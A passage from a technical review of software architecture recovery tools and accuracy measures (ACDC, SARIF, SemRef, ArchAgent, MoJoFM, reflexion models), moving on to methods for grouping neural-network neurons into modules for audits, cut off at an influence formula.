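SARIF also models topics in the text and removes unhelpful folders. If a folder has more dependencies crossing its boundary than inside it, SARIF merges the folder into its parent. To decide how far to trust the text and the folders, it groups the files using each kind of evidence alone and measures how similar the result is to a grouping based on dependencies. These similarities become the weights $w_{text}$ and $w_{folder}$. For two files in the same folder, the final strength of a dependency is

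$$w_{final}=w_{dep}\,(1+c\,w_{text})\,\frac{1}{1-w_{folder}},$$

where $w_{dep}$ is the original strength and $c$ is the correlation between the files' topics. For files in different folders, the last factor drops out. In Bash, $w_{folder}$ is 0.703, so sharing a folder makes a dependency about 3.4 times as strong. In Libxml2, where all source files are in the root folder, $w_{folder}$ is 0.068 and the effect is only 7%. Because SARIF judges text and folders by their agreement with the dependencies, errors in the dependency graph can also distort these weights.

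If two files have very similar text, SARIF adds an edge between them even when neither uses the other. Zhang and colleagues write that it does this when a text factor, $1+c\,w_{text}$, is above 0.8. For Bash, $w_{text}$ is 0.141, so the factor is never below 0.859 and the published rule would connect every pair of files. The intended threshold is presumably different, and anyone relying on SARIF should check its code. In any case, an auditor should leave these added edges out of the list of interfaces, because they show only that the files have similar text.

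In the last step, SARIF divides the weighted graph into modules with an algorithm that looks for densely connected communities. The user sets a resolution, and a higher value generally gives more and smaller modules. The default of 1.7 is meant to give 20 to 30 modules, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for understanding a system quickly, though they do not claim that this number is right for every purpose.

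### Tools that use language models

Several tools from 2025 and 2026 use language models to interpret code and describe its architecture. They differ in how much the model can change or add.

In *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code*, Hatahet, Knieke and Rausch (2025) use GPT-4o to select the "core components" from a class diagram extracted by a conventional tool. A script then removes everything else and adds nothing, so the model cannot introduce a false connection into this diagram. But in a coffee-machine program, two of the model's five choices were absent from the reference diagram, although the researchers considered them defensible, and in a dishwasher program, one of the five was irrelevant. Omissions are a bigger risk for an audit than unnecessary inclusions, because two components that interact only through a removed class will appear unconnected.

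*Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems* (Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which the language model writes the architecture itself but has to follow a blueprint. ROS 2 is a framework for robots in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Launch files determine which nodes start and under what names, so the source code alone does not fully describe the running system. The tool lists the nodes and the source files that define them, then records which launch files start which nodes or include other launch files. The model writes a diagram from these lists and a description of each node's interfaces, and a program checks that the diagram follows the blueprint.

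The user's main choice is the blueprint, which fixes the kinds of parts and connections that can appear. In this blueprint, a node is the smallest part, so the recovered architecture has no modules inside a node. The blueprint can rule out connections of an invalid kind, but a connection of a valid kind may still be false. Briechle and colleagues tested the new version on a robot system with ten nodes and one launch file. That file did not include other launch files or use separate namespaces, which are two of the complications the intermediate lists are meant to handle.

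SemRef, a tool by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs*, revises another tool's division. In ArchStudio, for instance, ACDC had produced 241 modules, of which one contained 246 files and 80 contained a single file. SemRef has a language model summarise each file, and the model uses these summaries to split large modules and merge single-file ones. SemRef then looks for misplaced files by calculating how strongly a file $f$ depends on each module $m$:

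$$S(f,m)=\frac{1}{|m|}\sum_{g}\frac{1}{u(g)}.$$

The sum covers the files $g$ in $m$ that $f$ uses, $u(g)$ is the number of files that use $g$, and $|m|$ is the number of files in the module. Widely used files therefore count for less. In ACDC's division of the pump, buzzer.c uses nothing in its own module, so its score there is zero. Its score for the dose module is $\frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1}{3}$, or about 0.08, because it uses log.c. SemRef would flag buzzer.c and prompt the model to choose between the two modules. A capable model would keep buzzer.c in the alarm module, despite the graph's misleadingly higher score for the dose module.

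SemRef next arranges the modules in a hierarchy and revises it until nothing changes. If the model proposes moving a module to a parent with which the module has weaker dependency links, SemRef asks the model to check again and accepts the move if the answer is the same. But a second answer from the same model is weak confirmation, since both answers may rest on the same misunderstanding. With a well-known open-source program, the model may also draw on an architecture it saw in training, so SemRef's first prompts include an instruction to disregard the project's background. The user chooses the initial recovery tool and the language model, but Llama 3.3 failed on the two largest test projects because it did not always follow the required output format.

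*ArchAgent* (Pan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draw an architecture diagram from summaries of the source files. The tool extracts references between files, classes and functions, and the model uses them to summarise each file. The tool then divides the summaries into groups small enough for the model to read. For example, if the summaries contain 500,000 tokens and the model's limit is 128,000, the tool makes four groups. Neighbouring groups overlap by 10% to preserve some of the links between them. The model also writes an overview that traces execution from the program's entry points. Finally, it draws a partial diagram for each group and merges the diagrams.

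The user sets the size limit for groups and can describe other programs that interact with the one being analyzed. Smaller groups give the model less context at a time, so it must rely more on the overview for connections between distant files. Leaving out information about connected services made the diagrams less accurate in tests with two models.

The parts of an ArchAgent diagram may not match files or other units that an auditor can test separately. In one program that converts database queries, a single Java file did the whole conversion, but the diagram showed it as a detailed process with its own parts. The maintainer found the diagram almost complete, so the detail was useful for explaining the program. An auditor would still need to find the code behind each part and compare every arrow with the extracted dependency graph. An arrow that isn't in the graph may represent a run-time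 connection that the extractor missed, or the model may have invented it.

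## How accurate recovered software architectures are, and what they are used for

Researchers usually judge a recovery tool by how closely its division of a program into modules matches one certified by the program's developers. Current tools put many related files together, but few of their modules closely match the developers' own. A maintenance engineer can still use such a division and correct it while working. An auditor who wants to check modules one at a time needs a more accurate one, because a single misplaced file can put a safety-relevant function outside the module where the auditor expects it.

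### What a certified division costs

Someone has to produce a reference architecture before anyone can compare a tool's output with it. Lutellier and colleagues report that this took an average of 107 hours per system for seven systems of 70,000 to 280,000 lines of code.

Their two-year effort on Chromium, which has nearly 10 million lines of code, began when they showed one of its developers the modules that ACDC had found. The developer said most of them made no sense and suggested starting from the modules in Chromium's build files. The researchers wrote a simple program that groups build modules by folder, then spent hundreds of hours correcting the result. For example, the modules webkit_gpu and content_gpu are in separate folders, but they belong together because both help display graphics with the computer's graphics processor.

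A reference that starts from folders may favour tools that use folders. Lutellier and colleagues argue that the starting point makes little difference after so much manual checking. Still, certification often depends on one person's view of the system, as with Bash, whose sole maintainer certified its division.

### How the scores work

MoJoFM counts the operations needed to turn the recovered division $A$ into the certified division $B$. An operation either moves one file to another module or joins two modules. If $mno(A,B)$ is the smallest number of operations that works, then

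$$\text{MoJoFM}=\left(1-\frac{mno(A,B)}{\max_{A'}\,mno(A',B)}\right)\times 100\%.$$

The denominator is the number of operations for the worst possible division of the same files.

Suppose the infusion pump's developers certify three modules: dose.c with limiter.c and driver.c; alarm.c with buzzer.c and screen.c; and log.c alone. ACDC put log.c in the dose module and got everything else right, so one move fixes its division. The worst possible division needs four operations, so ACDC scores 75%. The three-module division with a slightly higher TurboMQ score needs two moves, one for driver.c and one for buzzer.c, so it gets 50%.

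Three other measures are common in this field:

- Architecture-to-architecture similarity (a2a) also counts changes, including added or removed files and modules, but divides them by the work of building both divisions from nothing.
- Cluster coverage is the share of certified modules that have a close counterpart in the recovered division. The overlap of two modules is the number of files they share divided by the size of the larger one, and the researcher chooses how much overlap is enough.
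- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) looks at pairs of files. It measures how often two divisions agree on whether a pair belongs together, with a correction for chance. Identical divisions score 1, and chance agreement scores about 0.

The table applies all four to the pump, with every score multiplied by 100. Its last row is a useless division that puts all seven files in one module.

| Division of the pump | MoJoFM | a2a | Coverage (over 50% overlap) | ARI |
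|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC's two modules | 75 | 94 | 67 | 70 |
| Three modules with higher TurboMQ | 50 | 94 | 67 | 14 |
| One module | 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

The a2a score is hard to interpret because even the useless division scores 81. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In one test for the SARIF study, Zhang and colleagues merged more and more of the modules in Hadoop's certified division. Coverage with a 10% threshold stayed at its maximum, while MoJoFM and ARI fell as they should.

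MoJoFM is biased towards many small modules because joining two modules counts as one operation, whatever their size, while each file moved counts separately. If a tool splits a certified module of 100 files in half, one join repairs it, but separating two merged certified modules of 50 files each takes 50 moves. MoJoFM is also designed to compare divisions that contain the same files. Lutellier and colleagues point out that a tool could therefore score 100% by returning a single module containing one invented file name.

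These weaknesses affect published results. When Zhang and colleagues ran ARC on the image-processing toolkit ITK, it had a MoJoFM of 76, the highest of any tool they tested. But its ARI was 0, and none of its modules matched a certified one at their threshold of 66%. Lutellier and colleagues had earlier measured a MoJoFM of 24 for ARC on the same version of ITK, with different settings. A MoJoFM score is therefore most useful for comparing tools within one study, alongside at least one other measure.

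None of the four measures depends on what a file does. They penalize misplacing the pump's limiter as much as misplacing its log, although only the limiter restricts the dose.

### Nine variants on five systems

Joshua Garcia, Igor Ivkovic and Nenad Medvidovic compared nine variants of six recovery techniques in 2013. ACDC and ARC usually did best, but even their accuracy left much room for improvement. In 2017, Lutellier and colleagues tested the same variants with better dependency data on five systems, ranging in size from ArchStudio, with 55,000 lines of code, to Chromium. They also added two simple baselines, the program's folder structure and k-means, a general-purpose clustering method that sorts items into a chosen number of groups around average positions.

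The table shows MoJoFM scores for ACDC, k-means and the folder structure. ACDC and k-means used symbol dependencies, with interface-only resolution for calls whose target is known only at run time. The last column gives the share of certified modules that ACDC matched with more than 50% overlap.

| System | Certified modules | ACDC | k-means | Folders | Matched by ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
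| Bash | 14 | 57 | 55 | 57 | 27% |
| ArchStudio | 57 | 77 | 39 | 88 | 56% |
| Hadoop | 67 | 41 | 29 | 63 | 7% |
| ITK | 11 | 52 | 39 | 59 | 0% |
| Chromium | 67 | 73 | 43 | 69 | 17% |

ACDC was the only technique that consistently matched or beat k-means across the measures. WCA and LIMBO generally did worse than k-means, and Bunch beat it only on some measures. On ArchStudio and Hadoop, the folder structure was closer to the certified division than the output of any recovery tool.

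The last column matters most for an audit. Although ACDC scored 73 on Chromium, about five in six certified modules had no majority match, and on ITK no certified module had one. If an auditor treated ACDC's modules as the real ones, most checks would cover some files from the intended module and some from others.

More accurate dependencies improved recovery, though not on every measure. Replacing include dependencies with symbol dependencies raised a2a by 9 percentage points on average. On ArchStudio, it raised ACDC's majority matches from 9% to as much as 56%. The change in MoJoFM was not statistically significant. On Bash, every dependency-based technique except ACDC scored higher on MoJoFM with the less accurate include dependencies. Adding transitive dependencies lowered MoJoFM by about 5 points on average.

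Using whole build modules as nodes produced some of the largest gains. On Chromium, the MoJoFM score of one WCA variant rose from 23 to 76. But developers had already grouped the files into these modules, so the tool's input already contained much of the structure it was meant to recover.

For calls whose target is known only at run time, class hierarchy analysis is the safer way to list connections, but it made some groupings worse. ACDC's MoJoFM fell from 77 to 60 on ArchStudio and from 41 to 29 on Hadoop, probably because the extra edges hide the boundaries between modules. An auditor can use the graph without those edges to propose modules and the larger graph to list the connections between them.

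The ranking of the techniques also depended on the type of dependency used as input. On Bash, k-means had the highest MoJoFM score with include or transitive dependencies, while ACDC had or shared the highest score with the other three types. Five systems are too few to explain such differences, and Lutellier and colleagues did not name a best technique. They also noted that no score can show whether a recovered architecture is good enough for developers to use.

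### Well-separated modules can be the wrong ones

TurboMQ can be calculated without a certified division, but the ArchStudio results show the danger of relying on it where none exists. Lutellier and colleagues divided TurboMQ by the number of modules, so that 100 is the maximum. In the test behind the ACDC and Bunch rows, they ignored calls whose targets are known only at run time. For the folders, they calculated TurboMQ from symbol dependencies.

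| Division of ArchStudio | Normalised TurboMQ | MoJoFM |
|---|---|---|
| Bunch (first-improvement search) | 85 | 47 |
| ACDC | 84 | 78 |
| Folder structure | 26 | 88 |

Bunch and ACDC have almost the same TurboMQ score, but ACDC's division is much closer to the certified one. The folder structure has by far the lowest TurboMQ score but matches the certified division best. Lutellier and colleagues attribute very high TurboMQ scores in this test partly to the missing calls. Without those calls, the dependency graph falls into separate pieces, and a tool can easily find modules with few connections between them. They also warn that the missing calls can inflate MoJoFM, because some files drop out of the graph.

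An incomplete graph can make a program look more modular than it is. Similarly, an auditor who measures only some of the connections between neurons could overestimate how modular a neural network is. Putting everything in a single module also gets a perfect normalised score, because there are no boundaries for connections to cross.

### What folders, names and declared boundaries contribute

Zhang and colleagues compared SARIF with nine earlier tools or variants on nine systems and reported that it was 36.1% more accurate than the best of them. This figure is the average relative lead across five measures, with individual leads ranging from 3% on a2a to 78% on ARI. SARIF's mean MoJoFM was 61, compared with 47 for the best earlier tools, and its mean ARI was 39, compared with a previous best of 22. However, only 20% of certified modules had a counterpart with at least 66% overlap.

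Part of the remaining error comes from the number of modules. The developers of OODT, a data-management system, certified a division of the system into 216 modules. At its default setting, SARIF produced 28 modules and scored 29 on MoJoFM. After Zhang and colleagues multiplied the resolution setting by 20, it produced 180 modules and scored 56. They knew the right number of modules from the certified division, but someone auditing an undocumented system would not.

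Some disagreements between recovered and published architectures are about purpose. A published diagram of one camera program separates the device that sends video from the one that receives it, but Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the program's 26 data-processing files served both sides. They considered SARIF's architecture more reasonable because it kept the data-processing files together. SARIF's grouping might be more useful for investigating faults in shared code, while the diagram's division might be better for determining what the receiving device can do.

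Java now lets developers declare modules in the source code, so researchers can get reference architectures without years of interviews. *Embedding Software Intent* (He, Huai and colleagues, 2025) used 20 projects with such declarations to test ClassLAR, a tool that reads only the full names of classes. A language model turns each name into a list of numbers, and the tool groups classes whose names have similar numbers. It then merges single-class modules into larger ones and keeps each Java package in one module.

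He and colleagues measured completeness, which is highest when each developer module stays together, and homogeneity, which is highest when no recovered module mixes classes from several developer modules. ClassLAR scored 56% on completeness and 77% on homogeneity. SARIF without access to file paths scored 37% and 31%, although it also used dependencies and the text of the code. The researchers removed the paths because developers usually give each module its own folder, so the paths would have revealed much of the developers' grouping.

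SARIF nevertheless scored higher than ClassLAR on modularisation quality, with 19% against 16%. It tended to produce a few large modules. For one version of the Java Development Kit, it produced 12, while the developers had declared 69. More connections fall inside large modules, so they can score well without matching the developers' design.

Full class names include package names, and developers normally put a whole package in one module, so the names reflect many of the developers' own decisions about structure. Giving ClassLAR the complete source code instead of these names made its results much worse, with completeness falling by 29 percentage points. Extra information can make module boundaries harder to recover if most of it is irrelevant to them.

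Recovery is easier still when the boundaries already exist in the running system, as in a microservice application, which consists of separate programs that communicate over a network. Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of static analysis architecture recovery tools for microservice applications*, found 13 freely available tools that analyse such applications without running them. They managed to run nine of the tools and tested them on 17 small and medium-sized Java applications with manually created diagrams.

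Each tool's F1 score combines precision (the share of reported items that are real) with recall (the share of real items that the tool reports). The best tool scored 0.86, and a combination of four tools scored 0.91. These scores can't be compared with MoJoFM scores because the tasks differ. A microservice tool mostly has to find services that developers have already separated and that deployment files often list, rather than decide how to group thousands of files.

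Schneider and colleagues note that connections are harder to detect than components, because services can communicate through direct requests, message queues or shared infrastructure. An auditor needs the connections too, so an overall F1 score may be a misleading measure of how complete the recovered architecture is. Recall for connections alone would be more informative.

### Measured results of language-model tools

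In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used SemRef to revise 90 divisions that ten tools or tool variants had produced for nine systems. All 90 improved. Mean MoJoFM rose from 39 to 67 and mean ARI from 11 to 38. When SemRef started from SARIF's divisions, MoJoFM ranged from 61 to 92 across the systems.

SemRef produces a hierarchy of modules, and Zhang and colleagues scored the level whose number of modules was closest to the certified number, which helped its score somewhat. Without this choice, the gains were smaller but still substantial, with a mean MoJoFM of 57 for the top level and 63 for the lowest.

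GPT-4o-mini, the model used for the main tests, may also have been trained on some of the certified divisions, since six of the nine were public before its training data ended. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in improvement between systems on four of five measures, and took this as a sign that earlier exposure had little effect. With only nine systems, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. SemRef also improved results for the three systems whose divisions appeared later, which gives their interpretation some support.

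Refining Chromium with GPT-4o-mini cost less than three dollars. Three of the four other models tested did better than GPT-4o-mini on most measures, and all five are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Current models may therefore produce better divisions than the ones scored here.

ArchAgent, which draws architecture diagrams, has the highest published score among these tools, a mean F1 of 0.966, compared with 0.860 for DeepWiki, a widely used documentation tool. Pan and colleagues had 30 senior engineers compare ArchAgent's diagrams of eight large GitHub projects with the projects' published ones. The engineers marked layers, boxes and arrows, so the score is weak evidence of whether each source file is in the right module. The projects' architecture documents were also public, so they could have been in the language model's training data.

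Sas and colleagues instead tested whether recovered documents help someone rebuild the system. Language models wrote descriptions of 29 Python libraries from their dependency graphs and project files. A coding agent then rebuilt each library from a description of what its users wanted, either alone or with recovered requirements and architecture. In both cases, the agent also had a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests would import, and 30% of the tests.

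The additional documents made the new libraries' structure more like the original, raising F1 from 0.54 to 0.63 for modules that the list did not already reveal. But the share of hidden tests passed rose only from 33.7% to 35.8%, which was not statistically significant. The agent often ran out of its allowed steps, which may have limited both results. Even so, the experiment is a useful warning to auditors that an architecture can show how a program is organised but reveal little about how it behaves.

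Sas and colleagues also had a language model grade documents for 1,000 repositories. The best of three document writers averaged 4.1 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.0 for correctness, so a clear description of a module is poor evidence that it is correct.

### Compiled programs without names

Compiled programs resemble trained networks more closely than source code does. Compilation discards comments and folders, and developers often remove function names before release. A recovery tool can still extract which functions call one another, which data they share and where they are in the file. BCD, a tool that Vishal Karande and colleagues presented in 2018, uses all three to group functions. Location helps because build tools usually place functions from the same source file next to each other.

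Neurons in a layer have no equivalent of location. Swapping two neurons, together with all their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so their order contains no information about modules. Recovery methods are also easier to test on compiled programs, because researchers can compile a program whose source files they know, remove the names, and compare the recovered modules with those files. An ordinary trained network has no source files to compare against.

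A test of SARIF gives a rough idea of how much names and folders contribute. When Zhang and colleagues removed text and folders, leaving only dependencies, mean MoJoFM fell from 61 to 49 and ARI from 39 to 22. The share of certified modules with a close counterpart fell from 20% to 7%. SARIF was then about as accurate as the best earlier tools on most measures.

The reduced version still had information on whether each dependency was a call, an import or another type, and it worked with files that programmers had put together. A method for neural networks usually starts with less information. The low coverage score is a reason to expect difficulty in recovering exact boundaries in networks, although they may divide more or less cleanly than software does.

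### Maintenance and the prediction of problems

An imperfect recovered architecture can still help an engineer who has to change an unfamiliar program. The engineer can use it to decide where to look first, and will notice many of its mistakes while reading the code. Developers also compare the recovered architecture with the intended one to find places where the program departs from its design or breaks a security rule.

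Recovered modules can help predict which files will cause problems. In *Architectural Decay as Predictor of Issue- and Change-Proneness*, Le, Karthik and colleagues (2021) studied 466 versions of ten open-source systems. They divided each version into modules in three ways, using ACDC, ARC and the existing package structure. They searched the 1,398 resulting architectures for 11 kinds of "architectural smell", such as a circle of modules that depend on one another or one module that does too many jobs.

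The researchers counted the reported issues that had led developers to change each file. They labelled the lowest 80% of the data as low risk, the next 16% as medium and the top 4% as high. Machine-learning models then predicted a file's label from the smells affecting it. For some of the recovered architectures, precision and recall were between 70% and 95%.

The data for each system's model came from different versions of that system. Successive versions share much of their code, which may make prediction easier. Le and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they predicted problems in one system from data on others. Accuracy typically fell by less than 10%, so the smells seem to contain information that is not specific to one system.

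ACDC and ARC were useful here despite their low accuracy, because a prediction only has to be right often enough to direct attention to risky files, which a maintainer can then inspect. An auditor could likewise use recovered modules to decide where to look first. But a prediction of low risk would not justify skipping the rest of the system, because a rare and dangerous fault may leave no trace in past issue reports.

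### Checking an engineer's guess with a reflexion model

A reflexion model starts from an engineer's guess instead of an automatic grouping. Gail Murphy, David Notkin and Kevin Sullivan introduced the technique in 1995. The engineer draws the modules and connections they expect, then assigns the program's files to those modules. A tool compares the drawing with the dependencies in the code and reports which connections appear in both (convergences), only in the code (divergences), or only in the drawing (absences). The engineer investigates the differences, corrects the drawing or the file assignments, and runs the comparison again.

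For the infusion pump, an engineer might draw dose, alarm and log modules, expecting the first two to use the log and the dose module to call the alarm module when a request is too high. The comparison confirms both connections to the log but reports the call to the alarm module as an absence. Perhaps the pump never raises an alarm for excessive requests, or the two modules communicate through shared memory that the extractor cannot detect. Either explanation would matter for safety. An automatic grouping would not have revealed the discrepancy because it does not compare the code with an engineer's expectations.

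A Microsoft engineer used reflexion models to explore how to restructure Excel, which then had more than a million lines of C code. The model only had to be accurate enough, at the right level of detail, for the planned changes, and did not have to be a complete and certified architecture.

Ivan Bowman, Richard Holt and Neil Brewster compared the structure of the Linux kernel suggested by its documentation with the structure they extracted from its code, and found many dependencies that the documented structure did not include. According to Lutellier and colleagues, the kernel version in the study dates from 1996 and had about 750,000 lines, so the details do not describe Linux today. The study still illustrates why an auditor should check a plausible diagram for missing connections before accepting it.

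Reflexion models depend on the extractor as much as automatic grouping does. If alarm.c can stop the pump's motor through a function pointer that the extractor does not follow, the comparison will show no divergence, and the engineer may become more confident in an incorrect drawing.

### From a recovered architecture to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The tool evaluations described above compare groupings, mark diagrams, rebuild libraries or predict problems, but they do not test whether a recovered architecture could support a safety case. Even a MoJoFM score of 100% would show only that the files are grouped as the developers grouped them, not that the list of connections is complete or that the modules are free from interference.

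The reverse-engineered aviation software that Romanski and colleagues surveyed is a more relevant precedent. Certifiers approved most of these projects, but the developers had reconstructed and checked requirements, which is far more than grouping files. The reconstructed documents became part of the evidence because people had examined their content.

An auditor of inherited software can therefore treat a recovered division into modules as a first draft. The auditor can name the modules that matter for the safety claim, list the connections the argument allows between them, and use a reflexion model to look for others in the most inclusive dependency graph available. Each unexpected connection needs an explanation, a contract or a change to the program. Connections the extractor is known to miss, such as those made through function pointers and shared memory, need a separate search.

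## Grouping a network's neurons into modules

An auditor can group neurons much as they would group source files, by building a graph and clustering its nodes. Source code shows which files use which, but for neurons the auditor has to choose what counts as a connection. The auditor then has to decide how finely to divide the network, without folders or a certified division as a guide.

### What counts as a connection

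Researchers have built graphs of neurons from three kinds of evidence:

- Weights: the graph links two neurons if one feeds directly into the other.
- Activity: the graph links neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs.
- Influence: the graph links neurons that tend to affect the same outputs.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer both respond to French text, but only one of them affects the predicted next word. An activity graph would link them because their activity is strongly correlated. A graph based on weights would not, because neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other. Nor would a graph based on influence, because the two neurons don't affect the same outputs.

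Weights are the easiest evidence to collect because using them doesn't require running the network or choosing inputs. However, they show only the effects neurons could have on each other, and a graph that links only neighbouring layers misses the routes through a transformer's residual stream.

Activity graphs depend on the inputs chosen. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) links neurons whose activations are correlated, in networks that learned to choose actions by trial and error. Activations can be correlated even when the neurons don't interact. Measuring influence comes closest to what an auditor wants to know, but the results hold only for the inputs and outputs that the researchers examined.

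Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, clustered the neurons of image classifiers using two kinds of graph, one built from the weights between neurons and the other from correlations in their activity. They found no clear difference in the quality of the clusters, which surprised them because the weight graphs contained no information about how the networks behaved on data. Both kinds of graph ignored whether a connection was positive or negative. The same module could therefore contain a neuron that triggers a behaviour and one that suppresses it, which an auditor would need to tell apart.

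### How finely to divide

Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, pointed out that nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance and that results may change greatly with the number chosen. Watanabe therefore merged neurons step by step and kept every level of the resulting tree. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, one of four large clusters split into three at the next level. One of the three mainly affected recognition of 5 and 6, and another mainly affected recognition of 2. An auditor can inspect every level of the tree but has no rule for choosing one.

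Other methods use community detection algorithms such as Louvain and its successor Leiden. These move nodes between groups to improve a score, much as Bunch moves source files, and the result can vary between runs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ran Louvain ten times on a graph of GPT-2's attention heads. Nine runs produced five communities and one produced six. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the first result and the others averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.67. All five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, stayed together in every run. An auditor can have more confidence in a group like this than in heads that change communities.

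According to *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Louvain tends to split modules that run through the full depth of a network, because neurons connect only to neighbouring layers and such modules are less dense than ordinary communities. An auditor could then check the fragments separately without realising that they belong together.

### Clustering by weights

The best-known attempt to find modules from weights alone began with small networks that classified images. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 copies with shuffled weights. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Of ten networks trained by the standard method on a harder set of photographs, only one was more clusterable than all its copies, and five were less clusterable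 than all of theirs. The paper describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, replaced this work with a larger study. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Make each neuron a node and link neurons in adjacent layers, using the absolute value of the weight as the strength of the connection. In convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each containing the outputs of one filter.
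2. Use spectral clustering to give each neuron a list of 12 numbers, calculated from the graph so that strongly connected neurons tend to have similar lists.
3. Sort the neurons into 12 clusters with k-means, according to these lists.
4. Calculate the normalised cut, or n-cut, which is low when little connection weight crosses between clusters.
5. Shuffle the weights within each layer, repeat the clustering, and compare the n-cuts. Filan and colleagues used 50 shuffled copies for most networks and 100 for the largest.

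The shuffled copies are necessary because any network with uneven weights has some clusters. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all its copies, the arrangement of its weights, and not only their sizes, must contribute to the clustering.

Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads outside the cluster. The table shows this share for five networks. The first two are small standalone MLPs that recognise digits. The researchers pruned them by removing 90% of the weights. Dropout is a training method that randomly switches neurons off. The other three networks are larger and were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

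| Network | Weight leading outside, trained | Weight leading outside, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned MLP | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Pruned MLP with dropout | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All of these networks were significantly more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but the differences were small. In the MLPs and VGG-16, most of a typical cluster's connection weight still leads outside it. Inception-V3 has the cleanest clusters, but Filan and colleagues attribute this to the parallel branches in its design. Shuffling leaves these branches in place, so the arrangement of the trained weights accounts for only 0.3 percentage points.

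None of the small convolutional networks were significantly clusterable after pruning, and neither were any of 40 pruned MLPs when Filan and colleagues asked for two clusters instead of 12. Some networks had an n-cut near zero only because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks because the score gave little information about most of the neurons. An auditor should check the size of each cluster before trusting a low n-cut.

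Further experiments linked clustering to learning. MLPs that could not learn the random labels of 60,000 random images were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the set and became significantly clusterable. Networks also clustered more clearly, relative to their shuffled copies, when they had to recognise two different digits side by side and add them, a task with two independent parts. But training on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines did not produce cleaner clusters than training on the lines alone, so specialisation by type of input doesn't explain the clustering.

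Strong connections do not show that a cluster has a distinct function. To test for one, Hod and colleagues switched off each cluster's neurons in a single layer and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were highly important, but in several networks the typical cluster was less important than a random group. The clusters also responded to common features of images, though hardly any were specific to one class of object. Hod and colleagues recommend the method for finding groups that deserve closer study. The method does not identify what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

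### Clustering by shared activity

ULCMOD uses neuron activity to sort the neurons of Qwen2.5 language models into topic-like modules. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 7,000 text samples through models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They measured each MLP neuron's average response to each sample and rescaled the responses to make neurons comparable. The result was a table with one row per neuron and one column per sample.

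ULCMOD divides the rows and columns together. Each module $k$ consists of a set of neurons $U_k$ and a set of samples $S_k$ that activate them, so nobody has to name the model's functions beforehand. For a chosen number of modules, $K$, the method looks for the division $F$ with the highest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(F)=\xi(F)\,B(F),\qquad B(F)=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}.$$

Here $\xi(F)$ is the average response of neurons to the samples in their own module, and $B(F)$ rewards modules of similar size. The search starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron to the module where the neuron raises the score most, does the same with each sample, and repeats both steps until no neuron or sample moves.

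The balance score prevents the search from returning one huge module and many tiny ones, but it also makes small modules hard to find. If 100 neurons and 100 samples are split evenly between two modules, $B$ is 2,500. If one module gets 90 neurons and 90 samples and the other gets 10 of each, $B$ falls to 198, and the average response would have to be almost 13 times as high to compensate. A small group of neurons that handles something the model rarely does would probably end up inside a larger module.

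With ten modules in the largest model, ULCMOD scored about 50% higher than the best of five standard clustering methods. This is a weak test because ULCMOD searches for high values of this score. Yu and colleagues also used the average activity of each module to predict which of seven categories, such as coding or translation, a new sample belonged to. A simple classifier was right 75.4% of the time with ULCMOD's ten modules and 73.4% with those of the best standard method. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%. The modules carry information about a text's topic, but standard clustering captures most of it.

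ULCMOD imposes some of the separation between modules by putting every neuron and every sample in exactly one module, a restriction Yu and colleagues adopted to simplify the problem. A neuron that responds almost equally to mathematics and code has to go in one module or the other. The researchers also kept only samples that clearly belonged to a single category, which excluded mixed requests such as those combining translation and coding. The modules' activity therefore looks more distinct than it might in ordinary use.

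Some modules correspond to kinds of prompt rather than to functions. In one division into five modules, a language model summarised one module's samples as short, direct queries and another's as non-English content. Knowing that neurons respond to short questions does not tell an auditor what they compute. Yu and colleagues did not switch off any module to test whether the model lost the corresponding ability.

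*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) applies independent component analysis, a method used in brain imaging, to separate neuron activity into signals that are as statistically independent as possible. One neuron can contribute to several signals, so it isn't forced into a single module. But the grouping still depends on which neurons are active together, not on what effects they have.

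### Grouping by influence on predictions

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) group neurons that influence the same predictions and test the groups by ablation. Most of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer language model, using ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts.

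For each prompt, they took the model's most likely next token and estimated how much each neuron influenced it at the last position of the prompt:

$$\text{influence}=|h\times g|.$$

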